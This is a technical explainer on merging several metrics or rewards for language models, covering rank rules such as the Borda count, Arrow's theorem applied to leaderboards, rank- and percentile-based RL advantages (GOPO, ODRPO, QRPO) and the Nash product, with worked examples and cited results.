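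Ranks discard the size of each difference. If E's safety were 0.821 and its brevity 0.701, each 0.001 above A's, E would still beat A by pairwise majority, although A is 35 points more accurate. The Borda count has the same weakness. If B's safety were 0.87 instead of 0.90, B would fall behind E on safety, lose one Borda point and tie with A. It would lose the same one point if its safety were 0.83. A difference smaller than the measurement error can therefore decide the result.

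Fan and colleagues tested a cruder way of discarding the size of scores than ranking. They reduced each judge score to a yes or no and added up the results. The share of candidate groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 31.41% on one dataset and from 14.87% to 2.30% on another, which gives some idea of how useful size can be. Ranking the original scores would probably lose less, because yes-or-no scores create many ties, which count as errors in this test.

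When every score is pass/fail and candidates get half a point for each tie, the Borda count gives the same order as an unweighted sum of passes. Passing a metric always earns *n*/2 points more than failing it in a group of *n*, however many candidates pass. In a group of eight, for example, if seven pass, each of them gets 4 points and the one that fails gets 0. If four pass, each of them gets 5.5 points and each of the others gets 1.5.

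### How much the leaderboards changed

Two 2022 studies compared averaging scores with rank-based rules on language benchmarks. The systems they ranked are out of date, but the results show how much the choice of rule can matter.

Colombo and colleagues start with an invented example of three systems and six tasks, in which lower scores are better. Summing the scores puts the systems in the order A, B, C, and using ranks instead reverses that order. The reversal comes from task 3, where scores range from 10 to 15. The largest difference on any other task is 2, so task 3 almost entirely determines the order by sum.

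Colombo and colleagues compared rankings by mean score and by Borda count on three real leaderboards for language-understanding tasks, with 105 systems on GLUE, 24 on SuperGLUE and 15 on XTREME. Both methods put the same system first on each leaderboard. The correlation between the full rankings was between 0.82 and 0.92, where −1 means opposite orders and 1 means identical ones. There were larger changes below first place. For example, the system with the third-best mean on XTREME came sixth by Borda count.

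The methods agreed much less when Colombo and colleagues had scores for individual outputs, such as single summaries or translations. They tried three procedures on nine datasets:

- average everything;
- rank the systems on every output under every metric, and add all the ranks at once;
- make one Borda ranking per metric, and then merge those rankings with a second Borda count.

The three procedures each produced a different winner in eight of the nine datasets. Correlations between the two Borda procedures ranged from −0.08 to 0.28, which is surprisingly low given that both add up the same ranks for the same outputs.

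Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, found cases where the winner of a major leaderboard changed. They re-ranked 22 entries on SuperGLUE, one of which was the human baseline, meaning the scores that people had achieved. Humans came fourth by mean score. They came first under the Copeland rule, and also under two rules that favour top places:

- the plurality rule, which counts only first places;
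- the Dowdall rule, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

The Borda count kept the same winner as the mean. On SuperGLUE, whether AI systems ranked above humans depended partly on the rule. No rank rule put humans first on GLUE, but the plurality and Dowdall rules raised them 13 places to second.

The two studies give different figures for how much the Borda count changes the rest of the SuperGLUE ranking. Colombo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 with the mean, and Rofin and colleagues report 0.24. The lower figure is probably an error, because Rofin and colleagues also found that the mean and the Borda count put the same systems in the top three, top five, bottom five and bottom seven. With 22 systems, that much agreement implies a correlation of at least about 0.48.

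When ranks replace scores, the points for each place still act as weights, and so does the number of metrics of each type. Rofin and colleagues ranked seven small language models on performance, computational efficiency and social bias. DeBERTa had the best average performance. A Borda count with no explicit weights favoured DistilRoBERTa and DistilBERT, compressed models that run efficiently, because there were four efficiency measures for every task. Weights of 0.4 for performance and 0.3 each for efficiency and bias put DistilBERT first. With the same weights, ranking the models within each group of metrics and then merging the three rankings put ALBERT first.

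### Ranks as a training signal

In training, ranks can replace the standardised rewards that GRPO uses as advantages. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that a reward model learns from comparisons, so the order of its scores is more reliable than the distances between them. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, gives the best response in a group an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, with equal steps in between:

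*A*ᵢ = 2 − (rankᵢ − 1) × 4/(*G* − 1)

Here *G* is the number of responses in the group, and the best response has rank 1. An invented group with one very poor response shows the difference from GRPO:

| Reward | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | +0.55 | +2 |
| 0.82 | +0.52 | +1 |
| 0.81 | +0.48 | 0 |
| 0.80 | +0.45 | −1 |
| 0.10 | −2.00 | −2 |

GRPO treats the first four responses almost alike, while GOPO separates them clearly. This helps if the reward model has ordered them correctly, but if the differences of 0.01 are noise, GOPO turns that noise into a large part of the training signal. GOPO's formula also assumes no ties. When all responses receive the same reward, GRPO's advantages are zero, but GOPO's ranks are undefined without an extra rule.

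Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on summarisation, chat and instruction following, with eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 compared responses from the GOPO and GRPO models after equal numbers of training steps. It picked a winner on each of five criteria, including helpfulness and correctness, and the response that won more criteria won overall. Training did not use this pairwise majority rule. For the 8B model, GOPO won 52–61% of the summarisation comparisons and 46–59% of the chat comparisons, depending on the training step and the randomness of sampling. After the last step, it won 54–58% in summarisation and 56–59% in chat. For the smaller models, GOPO's final win rates were between 49% and 58%.

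GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, but it makes larger updates at the same learning rate. Choi and colleagues calculate that the average squared size of the update's random part is 4(*G* + 1)/(3(*G* − 1)) times GRPO's, where *G* is the group size, or 1.71 times for groups of eight. They connect the larger updates to faster learning and faster drift from the starting model. Comparing GOPO with a GRPO run at a higher learning rate would show how much of the gain comes from the ranks themselves.

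Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, question whether an AI judge ranks responses reliably. They asked a Qwen3 model to rate eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts from 1 to 10, and collected each rating 16 times. The median agreement between the 16 resulting orders was 0.614, where 1 means the order was the same every time. They suggest that stable training needs about 0.9. Their judge was a language model writing out ratings, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the trained reward models that Choi and colleagues used.

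Their method, Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization (ODRPO), splits one whole-number score into a series of pass/fail questions: did the response score at least 2, at least 3, and so on? It then

1. calculates the share μₖ of the group that reached each level *k*;
2. standardises the pass/fail results separately for each level, as GRPO would;
3. multiplies each level's advantages by a weight and adds them up.

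The "Gini" weight, √*k* × (0.1 + 4μₖ(1 − μₖ)), is larger for higher levels and for levels that about half the group has reached. A second version, Gini-Median, also reduces the weight of levels below the group's median score.

ODRPO still takes account of size, since a response that is five points behind fails five more questions. It is meant to prevent one mistaken rating from distorting the comparison of the other responses. Consider five responses with scores of 8, 8, 7, 7 and 2, with each method's advantages scaled to the same overall spread:

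| Score | GRPO | ODRPO, equal weights | ODRPO, Gini | ODRPO, Gini-Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.71 | +0.68 | +0.79 | +0.92 |
| 7 | +0.27 | +0.31 | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| 2 | −1.96 | −1.97 | −1.92 | −1.82 |

Splitting the score slightly shrinks the gap between 8 and 7, so it does not help here by itself. The weights make the gap larger.

The measured gains over GRPO were small. Patel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested it on factual grounding, open-ended requests and instruction following. The average over the three benchmarks was 46.9% with GRPO, 47.5% with Gini weights and 48.1% with Gini-Median weights. The largest relative gain they reported was 14.8%, on factual grounding. Such gains depend on the baseline. Adding Gini-weighted ODRPO to MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation, raised factual grounding from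 14.2% to 16.0%, still below the 19.0% that GRPO reached alone.

### From one reward to several

GOPO and ODRPO both start from a single reward, so these experiments don't show whether ranks are a good way to combine several rewards. A developer could apply GOPO's formula to each score separately and then add the results. For the five invented candidates, the summed advantages would be B +3, A +2, E 0, C −2 and D −3, which are the Borda counts minus 6. If the developer added the scores first and then ranked the totals, the result would again depend on the units of each score.

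RLVR², described by Fan and colleagues, is closer to a rank rule for several scores. For each criterion, it keeps only the order of the responses and uses that order to estimate a Bradley-Terry value for each response. It then combines each response's values across criteria.

Percentile thresholds also use order, but they compare a response with a fixed reference policy instead of with its group.

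### A standard reward model already resembles a Borda count

Even a single reward may combine several opinions. When annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, the reward model still has to give each response one number. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under ideal conditions the usual training method orders responses by their Borda count. Here the count is taken over annotators instead of metrics. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random rival:

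Borda(*y*) = average over rivals *z* of *P*(*y* beats *z*)

Under ideal conditions, the developer knows these probabilities exactly for every pair, and the model can give each response any reward, independently of the others.

1. Training adjusts the rewards to minimise the error in the Bradley-Terry win probabilities, σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)).
2. At the minimum, a small change to *r*(*y*) no longer reduces the error. This requires the average predicted win probability of *y* to equal its average true win probability, which is Borda(*y*).
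3. The average predicted probability rises whenever *r*(*y*) rises. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

The result doesn't require annotators to behave as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Suppose three annotators compare every pair among A to E, and one cares only about correctness, one only about safety and one only about brevity. B then beats A with probability 2/3 and E with probability 1. The fitted rewards would follow the order B, A, E, C, D, although nobody set a weight for any of the three qualities. The balance depends on the mix of annotators, so adding a second one who cares only about correctness would put A first.

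Halpern and colleagues note that a Borda count favours responses that are broadly acceptable over those that some annotators love and others reject. Critics object that this can reward blandness. Real reward models only approximate a Borda count, because they are trained on few comparisons and must generalise to new responses. The result also depends on which responses are compared, since including near-copies of one answer can change the rewards.

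Many developers also replace the annotators' split opinions with a majority vote before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the implicit rule from a Borda count to the Copeland rule. With the three original annotators, the change would move E above A.

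## Is there a flawless way to merge several rankings?

No rule that uses only rankings is flawless. Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow listed a few modest requirements for merging voters' rankings and proved that no rule can meet them all when there are three or more candidates. The theorem also applies to leaderboards, with each metric as a voter and each model as a candidate.

### What Arrow's theorem requires

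The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions. For metrics and models they are:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts any combination of rankings that the metrics could produce.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the models, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if every metric ranks one model above another, the result does too.
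4. Non-dictatorship: no metric gets its way on every pair of models that it doesn't rank equal.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two models in the result depends only on how each metric orders those two.

Each familiar rule fails at least one of them:

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Social ordering, because it can produce a cycle |
| Borda count, mean win rate, Copeland rule | Independence |
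| Rank by correctness, and use other scores only to break ties | Non-dictatorship |
| Pareto comparison | Social ordering, because it leaves some pairs unranked |

### Cycles

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for such failures in HELM MMLU, which records several metrics for 23 language models of the GPT-4 generation on 57 exam subjects. On Formal Logic, three of the models had these results, where lower is better for time and length:

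| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Whichever model a developer picks, another is better on two of the three metrics.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. That figure makes cycles seem more common than they are, because they searched every set of three metrics out of six and counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle. In a separate test using only accuracy, time and length, they compared 83 sets of three to nine models on every subject. Pairwise majority gave a ranking without cycles in 3,825 of 4,731 cases, or 81%.

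The Formal Logic results and the five invented candidates are enough to prove a simple version of Arrow's theorem. Suppose a rule satisfies independence and treats all metrics alike and all candidates alike. Whenever three metrics split two to one over a pair, the rule must then respond in the same way, and it has three options:

- It can side with the two metrics, which produces the cycle on Formal Logic.
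- It can side with the one metric, which produces the same cycle in reverse.
- It can declare a tie. The invented scores split two to one over A and B, and also over A and E, so A would tie with both. B and E would then have to tie with each other, but B beats E on all three scores, so weak Pareto puts B ahead.

Arrow's theorem is stronger because it doesn't assume equal treatment. It only assumes that no metric is a dictator.

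### Reversals caused by a third candidate

The Borda count never produces cycles, but it breaks independence. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models on High School World History and ordered them by average rank on accuracy, time and length, which gives the same order as a Borda count. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 moved up to third and fourth, and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude 3 Opus down one place on time without affecting GPT-3.5. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair among the original 15.

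The invented table behaves in the same way. Without E, the Borda count is:

| Candidate | Correctness | Safety | Brevity | Total without E | Total with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Without E, A wins by 7 to 6. Adding E gives B three more points, because B beats E on every score, but gives A only one, because A beats E only on correctness. B then wins by 9 to 8, so adding E changes the winner from A to B even though nobody would choose E over B.

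Strictly, Arrow's condition is about changing the rankings of a fixed set of candidates, not adding one, but the Borda count fails that version too. If all five candidates stayed and E came last on every score, A would win by 10 to 9, even though the order of A and B would be unchanged on every score.

### Is the third candidate really irrelevant?

Some critics reject the independence condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerry Mackie objects that it excludes information that is relevant in the ordinary sense. In the 2000 American presidential election, for example, the condition would require the ranking of Bush and Gore not to depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, calls the condition unjustifiably strong and argues that a modified version removes the impossibility.

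For metrics, the positions of other models can be useful evidence about how A and B compare. If many models fall between A and B on correctness, the gap between A and B is probably large, but a rule that satisfies independence must ignore this. The evidence is only good if the other models are a fair sample. On a leaderboard, the sample depends on which models people submit, and a developer can submit extra ones to skew it.

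In reward modelling, the sample of responses depends on what a language model happened to write. A standard reward model roughly follows a Borda count over its annotators, so it has the same weakness. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many versions of one answer, with different wording or a different order of explanation. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to deal with. Suppose E is a near-copy of B that is slightly worse in every respect. When the same three annotators, who each care about a single quality, compare A through D, the fitted reward is highest for A. Adding E to the comparisons makes B's reward the highest. Halpern and colleagues describe a requirement that would prevent this: near-copies should receive nearly the same reward, and adding one should hardly change the rewards of unrelated responses.

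### Combinations of rankings that cause no trouble

Arrow's first condition demands that a rule handle any combination of rankings, but real metrics don't produce every combination. Pairwise majority always satisfies independence and weak Pareto, so it works well wherever cycles can't occur. Gordienko and colleagues test for three patterns that exclude them:

- Rankings are single-peaked if one can place the models along a line so that each metric has a best point on it, and ranks models lower the further they lie from that point on either side.
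- Rankings are group-separable if every set of three or more models splits into two groups, with each metric ranking one whole group above the other. Different metrics may put different groups on top.
- Rankings are distance-restricted to degree 1 if any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The first two patterns guarantee a majority ranking without cycles if the number of metrics is odd. The third guarantees this for any number of metrics, odd or even, as long as there are three or more.

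On the subject Human Aging, GPT-4-1106 is the most accurate of three models, GPT-4-0613 gives the shortest answers and GPT-3.5 is the fastest. Pairwise majority still gives a clear order: GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-1106. The rankings are single-peaked, which means the models can be placed on a line (here GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5) so that each metric's ranking falls in either direction from its top model. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with single-peaked rankings and an odd number of voters (here, metrics), the median of the top choices wins. With only three models, the rankings are single-peaked exactly when at least one model never comes last. On Formal Logic, each model came last on one metric, so the rankings were not single-peaked.

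The rankings of the invented candidates are not single-peaked. If they were, only the candidates at the two ends of the line could come last, but three candidates do: E on correctness, D on safety and C on brevity. The rankings are group-separable, though. Correctness puts A, C and D above B and E, the other two scores put B and E above A, C and D, and all three scores put A first within the larger group. Pairwise majority was therefore guaranteed to produce a ranking without cycles, which was B, E, A, C, D.

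### How often the patterns occur

Gordienko and colleagues paired each of their 83 sets of models with each of 42 sets of three to six metrics, which gave 3,486 settings. Four of the six available metrics were variants of accuracy, and the other two were time and length. To test for single-peakedness, they tried every order of the models along a line. For group-separability, they searched for a way to split the models, then for splits within each part. For distance restriction, they counted the pairs of models on which two metrics disagreed.

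Rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 settings (41%), group-separable in 1,208 (35%) and distance-restricted in 461 (13%). At least one of these patterns held on all subjects in 1,620 settings (46%). However, 451 of the single-peaked settings used four or six metrics, and single-peakedness alone does not guarantee a ranking with those numbers of metrics.

The results depend heavily on which metrics are in the set. The next table shows the share of individual results, each for one set of models on one subject, when there are three metrics:

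| Accuracy metrics in the set | Efficiency metrics in the set | Majority ranking without cycles | Group-separable | Single-peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| 2 | 1 | 99.94% | 88.3% | 82.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 80.8% | 53.6% | 39.8% |

The accuracy metrics differ only in how much extra text or formatting variation they allow, so they rank models almost identically. Two of them can outvote the efficiency metric on nearly every pair. The 99.94% in the second row is therefore less encouraging than it looks, since the ranking has no cycles mainly because efficiency hardly affects it. The last row is the better guide for developers who want to balance different qualities.

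Single-peaked rankings also become rarer as the number of models grows. With three metrics, they occurred in 93% of results for three models, 59% for five and 23% for nine. The rate for nine models is still far above chance, since random rankings of nine models are single-peaked in only 0.004% of cases.

The majority results can be free of cycles even if none of the patterns holds. Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking those results directly, then looking for a model that beats every other. If there isn't one, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and choose within that group based on the application's priorities. They tried this on 80 OpenML datasets, comparing seven classifiers on accuracy, training time and prediction time. Only four datasets fitted one of the patterns, but 40 had a complete majority ranking. Another 21 had a model that beat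 all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 could be narrowed to a shortlist.

Adding a model can't reverse a pairwise majority result, but it can create a cycle. On Formal Logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 whether or not GPT-3.5 is present, but once GPT-3.5 is added, no model wins overall.

### More varied benchmarks are less stable

Merging rankings is easiest when the metrics agree, which is also when there is least reason to use several. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured this tension, treating tasks as the voters. They define diversity as

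*W* = 1 − 12*S* / (*n*²(*m*³ − *m*))

for *n* tasks and *m* models. To get *S*, one adds up each model's ranks over all tasks, subtracts the average total from each total, and sums the squares of the differences. *W* is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically, and close to 1 if their rankings are unrelated. For the five invented candidates, with the three scores as tasks, it is 0.71.

Their second measure, sensitivity, is how much a change that shouldn't matter can alter the ranking. For seven benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones and searched for the combination of replacements that changed the ranking most. On average, random answers shrink the differences between models on a task without changing their order. When scores are averaged, this has the same effect as lowering the task's weight, so the experiment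 measures how much the ranking depends on the weights.

Diversity and sensitivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.96 when sensitivity was measured as the share of pairs that changed order. OpenLLM, a leaderboard that mixes mathematics, science and common-sense questions, had a diversity of 0.82, and the search reversed 54% of its pairs. The more uniform GLUE had a diversity of 0.16, and the search reversed 11% of its pairs. These are worst cases, in which a task could lose 99% or more of its weight. When no task could lose more than half its weight, the search still reversed 13% of OpenLLM's pairs and moved one model by 45% of the maximum possible distance.

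For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt kept the top 20% of models and searched for the selection of weaker models that would most change the top models' order. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved by half the possible distance or more. The correlation with diversity was lower here, at 0.61 for the share of reversed pairs, perhaps because they had to estimate missing scores to calculate diversity.

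Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. But if every task ranks one model above another, no set of positive weights can reverse the two models' order, and neither can adding a third model to a win-rate ranking.

### Does it help to keep the size of the scores?

Arrow's theorem covers rules that see only rankings, so an obvious remedy is to use the scores themselves. The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to include such information. He showed that the impossibility remains if each score has its own unit and its own zero point, and the result must not depend on either. The reason is short:

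1. By independence, a rule that compares A with B may use only the scores of A and B.
2. On each score where they differ, a change of zero and unit turns those two numbers into 1 and 0. With correctness scores of 90 and 60, one subtracts 60 and divides by 30. With scores of 61 and 60, one subtracts 60 and divides by 1.
3. A lead of 30 points must therefore count for exactly as much as a lead of 1 point. Only the order is left, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

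Keeping the sizes helps only if the rule drops one of these demands. Standardised weights violate independence because the size of a lead then depends on the other candidates, which is why adding response F reversed the order of A and B. A weighted sum with fixed weights satisfies independence, but its result depends on the units. Zhang and Hardt add that a shared unit isn't enough, because a point of accuracy may be much easier to gain on one task than on another, and an average then rewards progress on the easier task.

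### The Nash product

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the scores instead of adding them. It ignores units but needs a zero point for each score. With correctness as a fraction, the two leading candidates get

- A: 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.70 = 0.517
- B: 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.513

Changing the correctness scale from 0–1 to 0–100 multiplies both products by 100, so A still wins. The result depends only on the ratio between the two candidates on each score. A's correctness is 1.50 times B's. B's safety is 1.10 times A's and its brevity is 1.36 times A's, which multiply to 1.49, so A wins narrowly.

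Moving a zero point changes the ratios between scores. Suppose the designers set 0.60 as the lowest acceptable brevity and measure from there. A's brevity becomes 0.10 and B's becomes 0.35, which is 3.5 times as much, and B wins by 0.189 to 0.074. In a weighted sum, the same move would lower every candidate's total by the same amount and leave the order unchanged.

Zero has a natural meaning for some scores, such as the share of correct answers, but not for those of a reward model trained on comparisons, so an arbitrary constant could decide which response has the highest product of scores. In Nash's theory of bargaining, the zero point is what each party would get if they failed to agree. A developer could use the scores of the model already in service as that point.

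Candidates below the zero point also need separate treatment. With the new zero for brevity, D's product is exactly 0 and C's is negative. If a candidate fell below zero on two scores, the minus signs would cancel and it could rank above a good candidate. So the product can't be used on standardised scores, many of which are negative.

If the zero points come from the data, the ranking again depends on which other candidates are included. Suppose a developer rescales each score so that the lowest candidate gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Among A to E, A then beats B by 0.58 to 0.14. Adding F, a completely wrong response, raises B's rescaled correctness from 0.14 to 0.67, and B then beats A by 0.67 to 0.58.

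If the zero points are fixed in advance, the Nash product satisfies independence, because each candidate's product depends only on its own scores. But its exponents are still weights. Plain multiplication gives every score an exponent of 1, and lowering the exponent on correctness to 0.98 is enough to put B ahead of A.

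## How do percentile thresholds work?

A percentile threshold converts a score to the percentage of a comparison set that scores no higher, then requires that percentage to meet a minimum. Like a rank, the percentage doesn't depend on the score's units. The comparison set can be responses from a fixed reference policy, usually the model before training, or the group of responses the current policy has just generated.

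### A fixed reference or the current group

Suppose the reference policy's scores on one prompt follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Early on, the policy being trained writes four responses that score between −1 and 2. After more training, its four responses score between 3.0 and 3.3.

| Response | Early score | Share of reference | Late score | Share of reference | Share of group, early and late |
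|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.16 | 3.0 | 0.9987 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.1 | 0.9990 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.84 | 3.2 | 0.9993 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.98 | 3.3 | 0.9995 | 1.00 |

The percentile gap between the best and worst response, measured against the reference, shrinks from 0.82 to 0.0009. The percentile saturates as the policy improves, leaving less and less signal for training. If the developer estimates the percentile from 20 reference responses, all four late responses will almost certainly get exactly 1.

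If the percentile is computed against the current group of responses, it never saturates, because some response always ranks first and another last. As with GOPO, training therefore pushes as hard on differences of 0.1 late in training as on the early differences, even if the late ones are only noise.

GRPO removes this contrast when it divides by the standard deviation, which stretches the four late reference percentiles into advantages from −1.47 to +1.20. Saturation therefore protects against noise only if the training algorithm omits that division.

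### The quantile reward

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the percentile against a reference policy as the reward itself. For a prompt *x* and a response *y* with reward *R*(*x*, *y*), the quantile reward is

*R*_q(*x*, *y*) = probability that a reference response *y*′ has *R*(*x*, *y*′) ≤ *R*(*x*, *y*)

If the original rewards are continuous, so that ties are rare, the quantile rewards of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the original distribution. For example, the lowest-scoring 30% of those responses are the ones with a quantile reward of at most 0.3, and the same holds for any other share.

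Knowing the distribution solves a problem in training:

1. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the policy's drift from the reference policy. A small β allows more drift.
2. The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula: π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*. Here π_ref is the reference policy, and *Z* is the average of exp(*R*/β) over its responses.
3. Taking logarithms gives *R*(*y*) − β log *Z* = β log(π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)). Anyone who knows *Z* can therefore calculate how much more or less likely each response should become.
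4. With ordinary rewards, *Z* is very hard to estimate, because a few rare, high rewards dominate the average. For rewards on a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate takes about e¹⁰⁰ responses per prompt, a number with 44 digits.
5. With quantile rewards, *Z* is an integral over the even spread from 0 to 1, and equals β(exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt.

Older methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) cancel *Z* by comparing two responses. QRPO can learn from one response and its reward, and doesn't need the policy to generate new responses during training.

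The formula also implies that a response should become more likely only if its quantile reward exceeds a threshold of β log *Z*, which is 0.77 for β = 0.1 and 0.95 for β = 0.01. With β = 0.1, only the top 23% of the reference policy's responses become more likely. The best responses become about 10 times as likely, and a median one falls to about a fifteenth of its original probability.

Quantile rewards are not evenly spread when the original reward is pass/fail. If the reference policy solves a problem one time in ten, a correct answer has a quantile reward of 1 and a wrong answer has 0.9. If it solves the problem nine times in ten, the values are 1 and 0.1. The gap between correct and wrong answers is therefore smallest on the problems that the reference policy solves least often. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate estimate of *Z* for rewards with few possible values, but this does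 not widen the gap.

### What the experiments tested

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods. DPO and SimPO use only which of two responses is better, while REBEL uses the difference between their rewards. The chat results below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline. The LeetCode score is the average share of tests that a program passes.

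| Test | Before training | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Llama 8B, Magpie-Air data | 18.1% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Chat, Llama 8B, UltraFeedback data | 18.1% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Chat, Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air data | 27.6% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Chat, Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback data | 27.2% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| LeetCode, Llama 8B | 20.9% | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

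QRPO came first or tied for first in every row, leading the runner-up by at most 2.8 points. It also showed less bias towards long responses than DPO and SimPO did. REBEL showed less of this bias too, so the improvement probably comes from using the reward directly and not from percentiles.

The chat results provide little evidence about finely graded percentiles, because QRPO estimated them from a single reference response on Magpie-Air and from three on UltraFeedback. With one reference response, the estimated quantile reward is 1 if the training response scores at least as high and 0 otherwise. Using more reference responses helped when the training responses came from the reference policy. It made little difference when the training responses came from a stronger model, since most of them already scored higher than the reference responses. The experiments also used one reward at a time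 and did not include GRPO.

Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that quantile rewards become less informative once the policy becomes much better than its reference policy. They suggest training in rounds, using the latest policy as the reference for each new round.

### Adding quantile rewards

With several scores, a developer could calculate a quantile reward for each one and average them, but unlike the individual rewards, the average is not evenly distributed. If three scores are independent, only 0.45% of the reference policy's responses have an average above 0.9, compared with 10% for a single quantile reward, because a response rarely does very well on all three scores at once.

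QRPO's constant is wrong for an average of several quantile rewards because the average is not spread evenly. For three independent quantile rewards and β = 0.1, the correct threshold is 0.63, which 23% of reference responses exceed. The single-score threshold of 0.77 would raise the probability of only 5.5%. The developer can fix this by comparing each response's average with the averages of the reference responses, which gives a new quantile reward that is spread evenly. QRPO's constant is then correct, but a high percentile on brevity can still make up for a low one on correctness.

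### Mapping group ranks to a bell curve

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*, take percentiles within the current group and convert them into positions on a bell curve. A response's advantage is

*A*ᵢ = Φ⁻¹((rankᵢ − 0.5)/*N*)

where *N* is the group size, the lowest response has rank 1, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share into the point on a standard normal curve with that share below it. Tied responses get the average of their values. GOPO's group ranks have equal steps between advantages, whereas here the steps are wider at the top and bottom.

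The method limits how much one extreme reward can matter. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 1.53, while GRPO's standardising can produce 2.65. The cap also reduces, but doesn't remove, a problem with nearly solved scores. In the earlier example of eight responses, applying the formula to each score and adding the results would give the correct answer in the wrong format an advantage of −0.32, compared with −0.91 under GDPO. A wrong answer in the right format would get −0.18, so training would still favour the wrong answer.

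Chen and colleagues tested the method with a single reward while training Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images. Their full system, TACE, also uses the known answer to decide which tokens in a response deserve most of the credit.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | Bell-curve ranks alone | Full TACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 62.4% | 65.1% | 65.3% | 68.7% |
| MathVista | 73.8% | 76.2% | 77.6% | 80.6% |
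| MathVision | 47.4% | 48.8% | 52.8% | 56.6% |
| ZeroBench | 19.8% | 22.6% | not reported | 18.9% |
| WeMath | 54.1% | 56.6% | not reported | 45.6% |

TACE beat GRPO on three benchmarks but scored below the untrained model on the other two. Its average over all five was 54.1%, almost the same as GRPO's 53.9%. Bell-curve ranks alone raised scores by 0.2 to 3.9 points, but Chen and colleagues tested this only on the three benchmarks where the full system did well. They also took the GRPO figures from another paper.

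### A bar on every score

Percentiles can also support a rule that forbids trade-offs: a candidate must reach a set percentile on every score. Among the five invented candidates, the result depends on the bar:

- If each score excludes only its lowest candidate, A and B pass.
- If candidates must reach the median or better on every score, only A passes. B fails on correctness, although it is best on both other scores.
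- If candidates must be in the top two on every score, nobody passes. A and C lead on correctness, B and E on safety and brevity.

Bars that look lenient one by one can be strict together. If scores are independent, the shares that pass each bar multiply:

| Number of independent scores | Pass a median bar on all | Pass a top-quarter bar on all | Share each bar can exclude if half are to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
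| 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 21% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.1% | 13% |
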